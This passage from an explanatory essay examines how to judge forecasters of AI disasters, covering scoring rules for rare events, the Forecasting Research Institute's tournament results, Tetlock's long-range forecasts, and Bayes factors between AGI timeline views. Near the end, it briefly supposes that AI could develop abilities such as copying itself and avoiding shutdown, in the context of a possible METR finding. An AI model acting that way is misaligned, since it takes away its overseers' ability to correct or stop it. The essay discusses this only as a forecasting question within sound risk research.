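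Giving disasters extra weight, rather than scoring only disasters, causes a milder version of the same problem. If an event has a 10% chance and organisers multiply the score by nine whenever it happens, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting 50%. Lerch and colleagues recommend putting the extra weight on certain thresholds, such as "more than a million deaths", and scoring every forecast at those thresholds whatever the outcome. In their simulation, this ranked the ideal forecaster first again and the extremist last. Grouping questions by what forecasters predicted, such as all events they gave less than a 1% chance, is also safe because the grouping doesn't depend on what happened.

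*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that forecasters who expect to be judged only after disasters can exaggerate without penalty, because nobody checks their false alarms. Someone who predicted an AI disaster every year would look prescient after the first one. While nothing has gone wrong, it is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and trust people who dismiss the risk. If a disaster has a 5% chance each year, people who call it impossible will probably look better than an accurate forecaster for more than a decade.

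Lerch and colleagues found that the extremist's advantage disappears when most of the variation in outcomes is predictable. Forecasters probably have far too little information about AI disasters to predict most of that variation.

### From next year to the end of the century

When there are too few rare events to score, people who forecast ordinary events well may also be better at forecasting distant ones. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the tournament's 38 resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so more accurate forecasters did not tend to give higher or lower risk estimates.

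Skill may still carry over despite this result. The institute could measure only what people believed about 2100, not who was right. If accurate forecasters clustered around a moderate estimate while inaccurate ones split between very high and very low figures, the correlation would be zero even though skill mattered a great deal.

Thirty-eight questions may also be too few to tell who is skilled. Luck in the scores shrinks any correlation by the square root of the share of their variation that reflects skill. The institute's summary doesn't give that share. If it were a fifth, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and worry would on average appear as

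0.3 × √0.2 = 0.13,

and with 169 participants a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be significant. It is harder still to separate skill from luck because little happened on most of the questions.

Combining subjects could also hide a relationship between accuracy and worry about extinction. The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on climate technology, and the AI experts were much more worried about extinction. So on AI questions alone, the more worried group may have been more accurate, though that rests on four closely linked results. For now, the tournament gives no good reason to trust either side more about 2100, but it doesn't prove that no such reason could exist.

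There is little direct evidence of how well people make long-range forecasts. Open Philanthropy looked for it in old forecasts and found that many were too vague to judge or concerned things that nobody reliably measures any more. *How feasible is long range forecasting*, which reproduces the opening of that review, adds that the forecasters rarely put numbers on their confidence.

One exception is a set of forecasts that the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997. Specialists and generalists estimated the chance that various countries would acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 forecasts also covered changes to national borders, and the last of them came due in 2022. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) found that specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons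 but not on borders. Accuracy fell as forecasts looked further ahead, and it fell faster on topics where specialists had no advantage at short range.

That last result offers some support for using short-range records, since it suggests that knowledge that helps over five years can keep helping for longer. But Tetlock and colleagues list serious weaknesses in the study, including small samples, a crude measure of expertise and forecasters who had to rush. They also chose topics that gave forecasters a fair chance. Nuclear status and borders change slowly, for reasons that scholars have studied for decades, and the conditions behind them in 1997 mostly still held in 2022. The study therefore tested long-range forecasting under mostly stable conditions, while predicting the effects of superhuman AI would mean forecasting through a fundamental change in conditions.

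Even within a regime, a forecaster's short-range accuracy can differ from their long-range accuracy. Tetlock and colleagues describe forecasters who barely raise their estimates as the period lengthens. For example, one might give 50% for 5 years and 60% for both 10 and 25. If the true chance is one in six in each five-year period, the correct answers are about 17%, 31% and 60%. This forecaster is badly wrong about the next five years but almost exactly right about the next 25, because the first estimate is too high and the later ones rise too little, and these errors cancel out.

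How much a record should count therefore depends on how likely the skill is to carry over. Imagine that one forecaster's record makes it 95% likely that they are better than a rival on ordinary AI questions, and that there is a 30% chance that this kind of skill extends to questions about extinction. If it doesn't extend, either is equally likely to be better. The chance that the first forecaster is the better guide to extinction is

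0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 50% = 64%.

Even if scoring thousands more ordinary questions raised the 95% to 100%, the answer would rise only to 65%. Better evidence about the 30% would be far more useful, and studies like Tetlock's are almost the only way to get it.

### When both sides expected the same thing

People often use near-term results to judge a theory rather than a person. Some argue that if someone is repeatedly surprised by how fast AI improves, we should trust them less when they call the dangers hype. Whether this is fair depends on what the other side predicted. A result multiplies the odds between two theories by the Bayes factor, which is the ratio of the result's probabilities under each theory. If the result was equally likely under both, the odds stay the same, however impressive the prediction was.

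Eli Lifland expects AGI much sooner than Ege Erdil does. According to Epoch AI, a crucial difference between them is how closely each thinks benchmark scores track progress towards AGI. They could therefore expect similar scores next year and still disagree sharply about how much progress those scores would show.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Lifland's view gives a 70% chance that AI will pass some benchmark next year and Erdil's gives 65%. If AI passes, the result favours Lifland by only 1.08 to 1, and ten independent passes like this would favour him by 2.1 to 1. Their theories differ more on whether AI will complete month-long software projects without help. If they gave 60% and 15% for that, a single "yes" would favour Lifland by 4 to 1, and a "no" would favour Erdil by 2.1 to 1.

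Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's observation that models have become more impressive at the rate people with short AGI timelines expected, but more useful at the rate people with long timelines expected. If so, measures of usefulness should separate the two camps better than test scores do. Epoch adds that revenue doesn't fit this pattern well, because it seems to have grown faster than either camp expected. A result neither camp expected can still be evidence for one over the other, but to tell which, we need the probabilities each gave in advance, and not just their predicted dates for AGI.

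The dispute about extinction has the same structure. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. On these figures, the arrival of such AI would favour the sceptics by a negligible 1.02 to 1, though many people would probably say it proved the concerned group right. The groups disagreed far more about what would follow. The median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics.

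Results that would separate the two groups before 2100 were hard to find. The institute expects one of the best questions resolving by 2030 to narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between the median forecasters by only about 1.2 points. The question is whether METR or a similar group will find that AI has developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. A positive finding would worry the sceptics, who give more weight to demonstrations than to theory, and a negative one would reassure the concerned group. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI capability did not seem to divide the groups, so even a perfect record on those questions would give governments little reason to prefer either group's forecast for 2100.
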